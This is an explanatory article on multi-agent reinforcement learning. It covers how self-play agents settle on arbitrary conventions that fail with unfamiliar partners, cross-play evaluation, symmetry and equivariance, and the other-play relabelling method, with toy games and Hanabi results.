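# Arbitrary conventions, other-play and label-swap tests in multi-agent reinforcement learning

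## Cooperative games, self-play and unfamiliar partners

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and in cooperative problems they all receive the same reward. Agents that learn together can become very good at working with each other and still fail with a partner they have never met, even one produced by a separate run of the same training program. Often they fail because the task left a choice open, such as which side to pass on or what a coloured signal stands for, and the original partners happened to settle it in the same way. Other-play, a training method that relabels the task at random, addresses this problem. An agent may also come to treat its partners differently because of a visible feature, such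 as a colour or a name, that has no bearing on what they can do. Label-swap tests can detect this by exchanging the partners' visible features while leaving their behaviour unchanged.

### Two robots in a corridor

Two delivery robots approach each other from opposite ends of a corridor. Each can keep to its own right or its own left. They pass if both keep right or both keep left, but if one keeps right and the other left, they meet on the same side and collide. Their owner gives both robots the same score, one point for passing and none for a collision. Because this reward is shared, neither robot can gain at the other's expense.

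Each robot follows a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has seen and done so far. A simple policy is "Keep right whenever another robot is ahead." Each robot has only partial observation of its surroundings, because its camera covers just the stretch in front of it and it can't access the other robot's camera or software. A useful policy may therefore have to take account of something the camera recorded several seconds ago.

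The standard model of such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as having a set of agents, a set of world states and a set of actions for each agent. Probabilities govern how the agents' combined actions change the state and what each agent then observes. The agents share a single reward, which depends on the state and their combined actions. "Decentralised" means that each agent must act on its own history alone. A solution is a joint policy, meaning one policy for each agent, and its quality is its expected return, the total reward the agents collect on average. J(π₁, π₂) usually denotes the expected return when the first agent follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂.

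An agent alone in a partly hidden world can summarize its whole history as probabilities over the possible states of that world. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is not enough with two agents, because each must also predict its partner's actions, which depend on a history that only the partner has seen. Joint training supplies this prediction because each agent adapts to its particular partner.

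### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play means training or testing agents with the partners they learned alongside. Usually, one program controls all the agents during training and improves their policies together. Because training starts from random settings and involves random exploration, researchers repeat it several times. Each complete training from a new random start is called a training run, or seed, and runs of the same method differ only by chance. Cross-play means testing agents from separate runs together, without letting them practice together first.

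Researchers show the results in a table of pairings. Suppose someone trains corridor robots four times with the same method, and the robots learn to keep right in runs 1, 2 and 4 but left in run 3. In the table below, the row gives the run that supplied the robot at the west end, the column gives the run that supplied the one at the east end, and each cell gives the pair's average score.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
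|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Run 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Run 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 4** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, contains the self-play scores, which average 1. The other twelve cells are cross-play scores. Six are 1 and six are 0, so they average 0.5. This is also the long-run average if every run picks a side at random. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* and note that robots from independent runs would crash half the time. The table need not be symmetric about its diagonal in tasks where the two positions differ, for instance because one player moves first.

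The four perfect results on the diagonal show that each run found an optimal joint policy, but not whether agents from different runs can coordinate. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point with a task in which two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One run can end with both agents always sending 0, and another with both always sending 1. Each run gets a return of 1, but a pair with one agent from each run gets 0, and averaging the runs' own returns can't reveal this failure.

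A partner from another training run is still similar to the agent, because the same method produced both. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats cross-play as an easy first check. Agents that cannot work with partners trained from another seed are unlikely to work with those trained by a different method, let alone with people. Success in cross-play does not show that they can do either. Ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must work with unfamiliar partners of any kind, uses a broader test.

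### Zero-sum and cooperative games

Self-play became known for its success in chess, Go and poker, where this difficulty hardly arises. The two-player forms of these games are zero-sum, so whatever one side wins, the other loses. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, described games whose equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if players use strategies from different equilibria, the resulting combination is also an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games always have this property.

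Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff when the first player uses x and the second uses y, so the second player receives −u(x, y). Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, and consider the pair (x, y′).

- Since y is the second player's best reply to x, switching to y′ can only help the first player: u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′).
- Since x′ is the first player's best reply to y′, using x instead can only hurt: u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′).

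The same argument for the other mixed pair gives u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y). Combined with the previous inequalities, this makes all four payoffs equal. Two chess programs that had each reached optimal play in separate training could therefore meet for the first time without either doing worse than against its training opponent. Actual programs only approximate optimal play, so Treutlein and colleagues limit the claim to optimal opponents.

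With a shared reward the first inequality turns round. The second player's best reply to x is now best for both players, so u(x, y′) ≤ u(x, y), and as before u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′). Both inequalities limit the mixed pair from above and nothing limits it from below. Nash gave an example in which two players each choose between two options, both receive 1 if they match, and both lose 10 if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, and a player who brings one equilibrium's strategy to the other's costs both players 10. (The "non-cooperative" of Nash's title refers to the absence of coalitions and communication, and the category includes games like this one, in which the players' interests coincide.)

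Cooperative training has a second difficulty, easily confused with the first, which is that agents can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes the case where nobody sends information because nobody would respond to it, and nobody responds because nobody sends any. Better optimisation could in principle fix this, but it would not help the corridor robots, which already score the maximum with their own partners.

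### Conventions

The corridor robots have acquired a convention, a shared way of acting that works because the partner follows it too. The term comes from philosophy, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls David Lewis's 1969 account of it the received view. Lewis treated a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people gain by coordinating and have more than one plausible way to do it. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention, but eating and sleeping are not, even though everyone does them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out. A convention doesn't require an agreement. David Hume gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without speaking, which is similar to what happens in self-play.

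A convention is arbitrary if another would have served equally well. This is slightly stricter than the philosophical usage, which requires only that the convention could have been different. When two robots pass each other in an empty corridor, keeping right is arbitrary. If pillars made the left side slower for both robots, keeping right would earn more reward, so the task itself would favor that convention across separate training runs.

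*ConventionPlay* (2026) turns the idea into a definition that can be checked against a table of pairing scores. The benchmark for two policies is the lower of their self-play scores. They can belong to the same convention only if their score when paired is below the benchmark by no more than a small margin ε. Policies from different conventions score below it by at least a larger margin δ. Under this definition, two conventions can have identical self-play returns and still be incompatible, as with left and right in the corridor.

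An arbitrary convention can also be the best policy available. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each receives a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the other door and −20 if they split up. Following the signals yields −0.4 on average, because the rescuers receive conflicting signals 32% of the time. Ignoring the signals and always entering the same door yields 0, which is the best that any pair of decision rules can do. But "always left" and "always right" are equally good, and if one rescuer has been trained to go left and the other to go right, they will score −20 every time. Removing conventions altogether is therefore not an obvious remedy, since agents do better with one in some tasks.

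### Hanabi

Much of the evidence on conventions comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or rank in one teammate's hand. It uses up one of eight information tokens, which the team can recover by discarding cards or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives if someone plays a card that does not fit. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team runs out of lives, or when every player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. Each card on the stacks is worth a point, so the maximum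 score is 25. Under the published rules a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but many researchers let it keep the points it had, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to establish the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams make up the difference by using hints to convey more than their literal content. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives two typical conventions, hinting at playable cards where possible and discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest. The aim of the game supports the first, and even beginners tend to follow it. The second depends more on all players using the same discard order.

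Such understandings can contribute a lot. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each card played in 425 online games was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human pairs' plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. The gap also reflects more than convention, since a partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards will produce one too.

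Agents that learn Hanabi through self-play develop their own conventions. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then a leading method for the game, and paired them in every combination. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner played its second card. The twelve agents came from four slightly different network designs with three random seeds each, so the seeds alone do not account for the whole drop. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) observe in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a low cross-play score shows a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game the agents used it.

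### Markers and partner identity

Partners can differ in how they look as well as in what they do. A marker is a visible feature of an agent, such as a colour, name or index number, that does not itself affect what the agent can do. Suppose the corridor robots are painted orange or blue, and during training the orange ones always stop and wait while the blue ones always keep moving and pass on the right. A new robot could learn to drive straight ahead either when its partner slows down or when its partner is orange. Both policies earn the maximum score as long as colour matches behaviour. Once an orange robot fails to stop, the policy that relies on colour causes a collision.

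An agent that cooperates well with its training partners may depend on an arbitrary choice of action or signal, on who the partner appears to be, or on both. A robot that keeps right with every partner, whatever their paint, depends on an arbitrary choice but not on the partner's appearance. A robot that yields to any partner already in the corridor, unless that partner is orange, has a sensible rule for passing but depends on paint. Both dependences are present if each robot carries a number and the pair has learned that the lower number waits, since the robots use their numbers to settle an arbitrary choice. Treutlein and colleagues allow for this by including the agents' numbers among the labels that can be reassigned, along with the names of states, actions and observations.

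Cross-play can reveal a clash between left and right conventions, but it can't reveal that the robots rely on paint color if every orange robot in the test still stops and every blue one still drives on.

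## How self-play settles on an arbitrary convention

In the corridor example, every training run ended with both robots keeping to one fixed side, although the task gave them no reason to prefer it. The two sides are exactly equivalent, but two agents that only pursue reward will still end up choosing one.

### Symmetry, symmetry breaking and equivariance

A symmetry is a relabelling of a task's states, actions and observations that leaves its dynamics and rewards unchanged. Let φ be a relabelling that matches old and new labels one to one. Hu and colleagues call it a symmetry if three conditions hold for all states s and s′, joint actions a and observations o:

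- **Transitions:** P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a). The relabelled action leads from the relabelled state to the relabelled next state with the original probability.
- **Observations:** O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a). Each agent receives the relabelled observation with the original probability.
- **Rewards:** R(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′). The relabelled step earns the same reward.

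*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) also requires φ to preserve the probabilities of the starting states and map legal actions to legal actions.

Swapping "right" and "left" for both corridor robots meets all these conditions. Swapping them for only one robot turns a pass into a collision, which changes the reward, so it doesn't meet them. In Hanabi, every permutation of the five colours is a symmetry, so there are 120 relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. Permuting the ranks is not a symmetry, because a 1 must be played before a 2 and the deck holds more 1s than 5s.

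A symmetry φ also turns a policy π into another policy, φ(π). If π takes action a with some probability after the agent's history τ, φ(π) takes the relabelled action φ(a) with the same probability after the relabelled history φ(τ), so φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ). For example, "keep right" becomes "keep left". Applying the same symmetry to every agent's policy leaves their expected return unchanged, so reward gives no reason to prefer either version.

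A policy is equivariant if φ(π) = π for every symmetry of the task. Any other policy breaks a symmetry, which means it treats two equivalent options differently. In Hanabi, "when a colour hint marks a single card, play that card" is equivariant with respect to colour. "A red hint means play your first card, and a blue hint means discard it" breaks the symmetry between red and blue. When agents choose a side of the corridor only once, the only equivariant policy picks each side half the time, which earns 0.5 on average.

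In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) distinguish symmetry, which is a property of the task, from equivariance, which is a property of one policy. Breaking a symmetry can be harmless. For example, a robot that has a room to itself can always use the left of two identical chargers without any loss. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) therefore define a narrower fault in *Expected Return Symmetries*. A joint policy breaks a symmetry incompatibly if it earns more with itself than in cross-play with its own relabelled copy.

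### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the fault with a one-round game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever they receive 1 point, and otherwise nothing. Agents trained together can settle on any lever and earn 1 point every time. Agents that have not trained together have no way to tell the levers apart, so each pulls one at random. They match with probability 1/10, so their expected reward is 0.1.

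Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Swapping it with another lever would change the rewards, so it is no longer symmetric with the rest, and strangers can single it out. If both pull it, they get 0.9. If they choose at random among the other nine levers, they get 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. Mixing the two strategies is worse than always pulling the 0.9 lever. If each player pulls that lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the expected reward is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is convex in q and highest at q = 1.

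Agents trained to maximise self-play reward would never choose the 0.9 lever, even though it is the best choice with a stranger, because a pair trained together can get 1 point by agreeing on any other lever. In 30 training runs by Hu and colleagues, self-play agents scored 1 point with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play chose the 0.9 lever and kept their score with strangers.

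### How a small lean becomes a convention

The corridor robots show how learning settles on one side. Suppose the second robot keeps right with probability q. The first robot then earns q on average by keeping right and 1 − q by keeping left, so the advantage of right is 2q − 1. This advantage is zero at q = 0.5, but q will rarely be exactly 0.5 because training starts from random settings and explores at random.

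If both robots start with a 52% chance of keeping right, keeping right has an expected reward 0.04 higher than keeping left, so both shift slightly towards it. Each robot's shift increases the advantage of keeping right for its partner, so the next shift is larger. The table uses a simple learning rule in which each robot multiplies its odds of keeping right by e^d each round, where d is the current advantage of keeping right.

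| Round | Chance that each robot keeps right | Advantage of right over left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 71% | 0.42 |
| 8 | 87% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.94 |

If both robots had started at 48%, the same arithmetic would have led them to keep left. If they start with opposite leans, the stronger lean determines the convention in this game. When a robot at 55% meets a partner at 48%, its preference for right falls at first, but the partner's rises by more, and eventually both keep right. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test for a continuous-time version of this learning rule. The test can certify that a pair will reach a given equilibrium even if one player at first moves away from it.

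The result does not depend on this particular rule. In coordination games, both players usually end up choosing non-randomly. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) cites a proof that populations reach this outcome from almost every starting point, provided that an action becomes more common exactly when it gives a higher payoff than the alternative. However, the same paper shows that miscoordination can persist if agents respond to samples of other agents' behaviour and the sample sizes differ greatly. Choosing sides at random is also an equilibrium in the corridor, but an unstable one. In a similar game, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) could keep the players at the random equilibrium only by giving at least one of them an inherently unstable learning rule.

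In the lever game with one odd lever, self-play from an ordinary random start leads agents away from the 0.9 lever. While the partner still pulls all ten levers about equally often, the odd lever earns 0.09 on average and each of the others earns 0.1. A pair that started out strongly favouring the odd lever would stay with it, since neither agent could gain by switching alone.

Which option wins varies from run to run. As Muglich and colleagues explain, a learning process with no built-in bias treats a policy and its relabelled copy the same way, so it may end at either. *PopGen* (2026) tested self-play in Point-Mass Rendezvous, a task with four landmarks where agents can meet. Every self-play policy committed to a single landmark. In five experiments with four training runs each, the four policies covered an average of 2.8 landmarks. Four independent random choices would cover about 2.7,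 so the runs behaved much as if each had picked its landmark at random. In one experiment, all four policies chose the western landmark.

### A safe action that self-play abandons

In the corridor and with ten equal levers, strangers can do no better than guess. Forkel and colleagues use a three-action game to show that self-play can settle on an arbitrary convention even when there is a good alternative to guessing. Both players choose an action at the same time and receive the reward in the cell for that pair of actions.

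| | Partner: action 1 | Partner: action 2 | Partner: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only symmetry other than the identity swaps actions 1 and 2 for both players. The conventions "always 1" and "always 2" are both optimal in self-play, where each earns 2, but they earn −2 when paired with each other. In a large population split evenly between them, half of the pairings earn 2 and half earn −2, for an average of 0. Action 3 earns 1 whatever the partner does, and always choosing it is equivariant.

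At the start of training, action 3 is the best choice, because against a partner who picks all three actions equally often it earns 1 and the others earn 1/3 each. Action 1 becomes better than action 3 only when the partner chooses it more than three times as often as action 2. Meanwhile, any preference between actions 1 and 2 keeps growing. Suppose both players start with probabilities of 35%, 31% and 34% for actions 1, 2 and 3, and follow the learning rule used for the corridor. The probability of action 3 climbs to about 72% by the fifth round. By then action 1 is roughly ten times as common as action 2, so it earns more than action 3 and begins to replace it. After twelve rounds both players choose action 1 about 90% of the time. If the starting probabilities of actions 1 and 2 had been swapped, the players would have settled on action 2.

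Both players have raised their score from 1 to nearly 2, but each will do worse with any future partner from a run that settled on the other convention. Forkel and colleagues prove that strong enough pressure towards random action during training prevents runs from settling on different conventions.

### Roles attached to an index number

The same feedback can tie a role to an agent's identity. Suppose two robots reach a doorway wide enough for one and score 1 if exactly one of them goes first. Many training methods use a single neural network for all agents so that it can learn from everyone's experience. If the two robots also receive identical observations, the network gives both the same probability p of going first. Their average score is then 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5.

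A common remedy is to add an index number to each agent's input. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues attached it to every observation as a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position. They called it role information and intended it for tasks that need specialised roles. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can represent a separate optimal policy for each agent if the observations indicate which agent is which.

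With the index, the network can send robot 1 through the doorway and have robot 2 wait. If robot 2 happens to wait slightly more often than it goes, robot 1 does better by going, which makes waiting better for robot 2. Another training run may send robot 2 first. If robot 1 from one run is then paired with robot 2 from the other, both go or both wait. If the robots are otherwise alike, swapping their numbers is a symmetry of the task, so the assignment of roles is as arbitrary as the choice of side in the corridor.

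Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, measured the effect in a repeated game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. Two agents sharing a network scored 0.50 without an agent index and 0.64 with one, while two agents with separate networks scored 0.88. In a game that rewards identical actions, the index lowered a sixteen-agent team's score from 1.00 to 0.55. The researchers also trained a network on the index alone, without observations of anyone's actions. In the game that rewards different actions, this network outperformed the one that received both index and observations at every team size they tried, so an agent in that game can choose its role from its index alone.

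Numbers also help agents spread out. In a task where drones must scatter, *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that giving each drone a unique number increased the average distance between drones from 9.1 to 13.3 for one of the network designs tested. These results show that numbers are useful for dividing up work, but not how much a trained team depends on which agent holds which number.

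Thakur and Singhal (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*. They trained a network to steer three agents towards three landmarks. The network received the agents' observations as an ordered list, with one learned code for each agent's identity and another for its place in the list. They then shuffled the list without moving any agent and matched each output back to its agent. The preferred action changed in about half of the cases (0.498, averaged over three training runs). The experiment can't separate reliance on identity from reliance on list position, because the shuffle affected both codes at once. A changed action also isn't necessarily worse.

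Penalising the network for this sensitivity reduced the changes to about 20%, but the share of time steps on which all three agents chose the same action rose from 19% to 74%. A network that assigns every agent the same action passes any shuffle test, so the penalty may have reduced the changes by removing the division of labour.

### Hanabi agents in 2020

Hanabi offers many more choices than the toy games, and self-play settles them too. In 2020, Hu and colleagues paired twelve Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) agents, which scored 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. The drop was not due to a single bad agent, since the cross-play average was still only 3.02 without the worst one.

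To find out what the agents had learned, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games for selected agents and tabulated how often each action followed each of the partner's actions. This is how they found the pair that disagreed about the meaning of a fifth-colour hint. If each of the five colour hints stands for a different instruction, there are 120 ways to match colours to instructions, all equally good in self-play.

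The size of the gap depended heavily on which agents were paired. A publicly released self-play agent, selected by Hu and colleagues for its cross-play performance, scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. SAD agents that were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable averaged 17.65 in cross-play without relabelling of colours. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement from this extra training to agents relying more on the literal information in hints.

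More recent work by Forkel and colleagues isolates the effect of the random seed. They trained agents with independent PPO, a standard method, using one network design and only weak encouragement to explore.

| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

As the number of players grows, self-play scores barely change but cross-play scores fall sharply. This may be because a larger team has more hints to misread and more players who can misread them. Later training methods have closed most of the gap in Hanabi, so these figures describe plain self-play, not the best that current agents can do.

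### Reading a cross-play gap

The usual summary is the gap between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score, calculated as the first minus the second. According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), people commonly take a small gap to mean that agents coordinate as well with new partners as with familiar ones, and a large gap to mean that they rely on arbitrary conventions. When every agent is competent with its own partner, a large gap proves that some of the policies are incompatible, but it doesn't identify the feature on which they disagree.

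Two Hanabi agents might assign different meanings to colours or discard their cards in different orders. Permuting the colours leaves the discard order unchanged, so a team can be perfectly equivariant with respect to colour and still clash with another team over which card to discard first. Muglich and colleagues give a smaller example. Two agents can match on one action and receive a point immediately, or match on another and receive a point one step later. Exchanging these options is not a symmetry, because the rewards arrive at different times, but the total rewards are equal and separate training runs can settle on different options.

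Weak agents can create a gap between self-play and cross-play scores even when their conventions don't clash. In one set of eight training runs, Wolski and colleagues found three policies that were noticeably weaker than the rest. These three produced three of the eight self-play scores, but at least one of them was in 36 of the 56 cross-play pairings, so they lowered the cross-play average more than the self-play average. Wolski and colleagues discarded whole implementations with low self-play scores before comparing the others, and they used each run in only one pairing per implementation when estimating averages.

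A small gap is also ambiguous. The four policies that all chose the western landmark in *PopGen* would meet there, but each would fail with a partner trained to go east. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five training runs did about as well with each other as with their own partners. This is good evidence that the runs were compatible, but it doesn't show that self-play avoids arbitrary conventions elsewhere, because roads may determine many choices that an empty corridor leaves open.

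Cross-play can also fail to detect roles that depend on an agent's index number. For two players, the standard calculation pairs the first player from run A with the second from run B, and then the first from B with the second from A, so every agent keeps the position it had in training. If robot 1 learned to go through the doorway and robot 2 learned to wait in both runs, both pairs score perfectly. But the robots collide in the doorway if both are given the number 1.

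## Other-play: training under random relabelling

Hu and colleagues introduced other-play in 2020. It changes self-play by training each agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner. A convention such as "a red hint means play your first card" then fails whenever the partner attaches that meaning to another colour, so the agents do better with policies that work under every relabelling.

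### The objective

Let Φ be the set of all symmetries of a two-player task, including the one that changes nothing. Self-play searches for the policies with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-play searches for the policies with the highest value of

J_OP(π₁, π₂) = average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ,

where every symmetry counts equally. With more than two players, each player's policy gets its own independent relabelling.

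In the lever game, agreeing on one of the nine 1-point levers has an other-play value of 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. The 0.9-point lever keeps its value of 0.9. In the three-action game, "always 1" has an other-play value of 0, while the safe action 3 keeps its value of 1.

The same calculation applies to signals. In a game that Forkel and colleagues analyse, Alice sees either a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can send "on" or "off" without losing points, lose 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The best self-play policies use the signal as a code, for instance "on" for cat, and earn 10. Swapping cat and dog is a symmetry that reverses the code, so the code's other-play value is the average of 10 and −10, which is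 0. Showing the animal earns 7 under every relabelling. Other-play therefore favours showing the animal, because Bob can then guess correctly without knowing a code.

### Why relabelling one player is the same as relabelling both

Hu and colleagues prove that J_OP(π₁, π₂) equals the expected return when each player independently plays a uniform mixture of all relabelled versions of its own policy. To play this mixture, a player draws a symmetry at random before the episode and follows the relabelled policy until the end. The proof uses two facts:

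- Relabelling both policies in the same way leaves the return unchanged, so J(ψ(π₁), ψ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂) for every symmetry ψ.
- Following every symmetry in Φ with one fixed symmetry ψ produces the whole of Φ again, with each member appearing once. Two symmetries in a row make another symmetry, and because ψ has an inverse, different starting symmetries always give different results.

The steps are then:

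1. By definition, J_OP(π₁, π₂) is the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over φ.
2. Apply a symmetry ψ to both policies. By the first fact every term keeps its value, so J_OP is also the average of J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂))) over all φ and all ψ.
3. Write χ for φ followed by ψ. By the second fact, χ runs through Φ exactly once for each ψ, so J_OP is the average of J(ψ(π₁), χ(π₂)) over all ψ and all χ.
4. Now ψ and χ are independent uniform draws, one for each player. This average is the expected return of the two mixtures.

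An equivariant policy is identical to all its relabelled versions, so its other-play value, J_OP, equals its self-play return. For a policy that breaks symmetries, J_OP predicts the average cross-play score. If separate training runs learn the same policy except that each breaks the symmetries at random, pairing two runs is equivalent to pairing two random relabellings of that policy, so the average score is J_OP.

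The objective depends only on the mixtures, so it can't distinguish between policies with the same mixture. In the corridor, "always keep right" and "always keep left" both have the mixture "choose a side at random". Every policy in that game has an other-play value of 0.5, so other-play gives robots that always keep right no incentive to change. The proof applies to robots that still draw a random relabelling whenever they meet. A robot that stops relabelling after training may still arbitrarily prefer one side.

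### The training procedure

Calculating the average over all symmetries would be slow in a large task. Hu and colleagues instead sample relabellings during training, which they can add to any self-play algorithm:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a symmetry φᵢ for each agent i, uniformly and independently of the other agents. Keep it until the episode ends.
2. Translate each observation oᵢ into φᵢ(oᵢ) before passing it to agent i.
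3. Let the agent choose an action in its own labels. Translate the action back with the inverse of φᵢ before carrying it out.
4. Let the environment compute the next state and the shared reward as usual.
5. Update the policies from the relabelled observations, the agents' own choices and the reward, exactly as in self-play.

In the environment's labels, agent i follows its policy relabelled by the inverse of φᵢ. Every symmetry is the inverse of exactly one symmetry, so these inverses are also uniform random draws. The agents' expected return is therefore J_OP.

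Each agent's relabelling must be drawn independently. If both agents received the same relabelling, a red hint might look blue to both, and a code based on the colour they see would still work. Hu and colleagues compare other-play to domain randomisation, in which engineers vary a feature of the training environment, such as the camera angle, so that a program learns not to depend on it. They call other-play an asymmetric form of domain randomisation because the agents act in different versions of the same episode.

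### Permuted colours in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues used the 120 permutations of the five colours as the set of symmetries for Hanabi. Suppose that in one episode player A's permutation leaves the colours unchanged, while player B's turns red into blue, blue into green and green into red. If A hints that B's second card is red, the environment registers a red hint, but B receives a hint that the card is blue.

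The red stack, the red cards in A's hand and the red cards in the discard pile also look blue to B, so the hint keeps its literal meaning. If the red stack has reached 2, B sees a blue stack at 2 and learns that its own second card is blue. But B can't tell which colour A saw. Over many episodes, a hint that A gives as red reaches B as each of the five colours equally often. If the two had agreed on a different instruction for each colour, B would follow the intended one only a fifth of the time.

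### Scores with other AI agents

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), with and without the auxiliary task of predicting which cards were playable. As with plain SAD, they trained twelve agents per method, three from each of four network designs. The designs had one or two ordinary layers before the memory, with or without a connection that bypassed it. Every pair of agents trained with the same method played 10,000 games together. The last column shows the cross-play average after removing the worst agent.

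| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score of plain SAD by 12.8 points and lowered its self-play score by only 0.04. Hanabi evidently has policies that score almost as well as the best self-play policies without assigning private meanings to particular colours.

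The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play by 15.1 points, more than other-play alone, although it involves no relabelling. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised it by another 4.4 points, but much of this came from avoiding a single very incompatible agent. Without the worst agent in each set, the gain was 1.4 points.

Other-play eliminated the contradictory codes for individual colours that Hu and colleagues found in plain SAD agents. Of the agents trained with SAD and other-play, the one they examined most closely tended to use a colour hint either to tell its partner to keep a card or to give the first half of a message that a rank hint would complete. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to understand.

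Hu and colleagues also tried three methods that did not relabel anything. Two of them were a cognitive hierarchy and k-level training. In a cognitive hierarchy, the first agent learns to play with a partner that moves at random, and each later agent learns to play with all the earlier ones. In k-level training, each agent learns to play only with the one before it. The best cross-play scores were 2.48 for the hierarchy and 6.87 for k-level training, and the self-play scores never rose much above 10. Hu and colleagues concluded in hindsight that these methods were bound to fail in the lever game, where the best reply to a partner that pulls levers at random is any of the nine 1-point levers.

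The third method trained a population of four agents by mixing them at random. Agents from two such populations averaged about 23.5 points when playing within their own population and 20 points when playing with the other. But both populations still broke the symmetry between colours, and they used colour hints differently. They cooperated well mainly because they rarely gave those hints. This comparison used less varied agents than the main experiment, so the 20-point average is not directly comparable with the scores in the table.

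Forkel and colleagues have since surpassed the other-play scores without relabelling colours. They used ordinary PPO but pushed agents harder to act randomly during training. Agents trained from different seeds averaged 24.45 in two-player games.

### Conventions that survive relabelling

Permuting the colours disrupts a convention only if the convention treats colours differently. The rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card" is the same after every permutation, so a team can use it throughout other-play training without losing points. Hu and colleagues found this rule in an agent trained using SAD with other-play. That agent was the worst partner for the most compatible agent trained by the same method. If a partner gives a colour hint to protect a card, the agent with this rule will play its fifth card instead.

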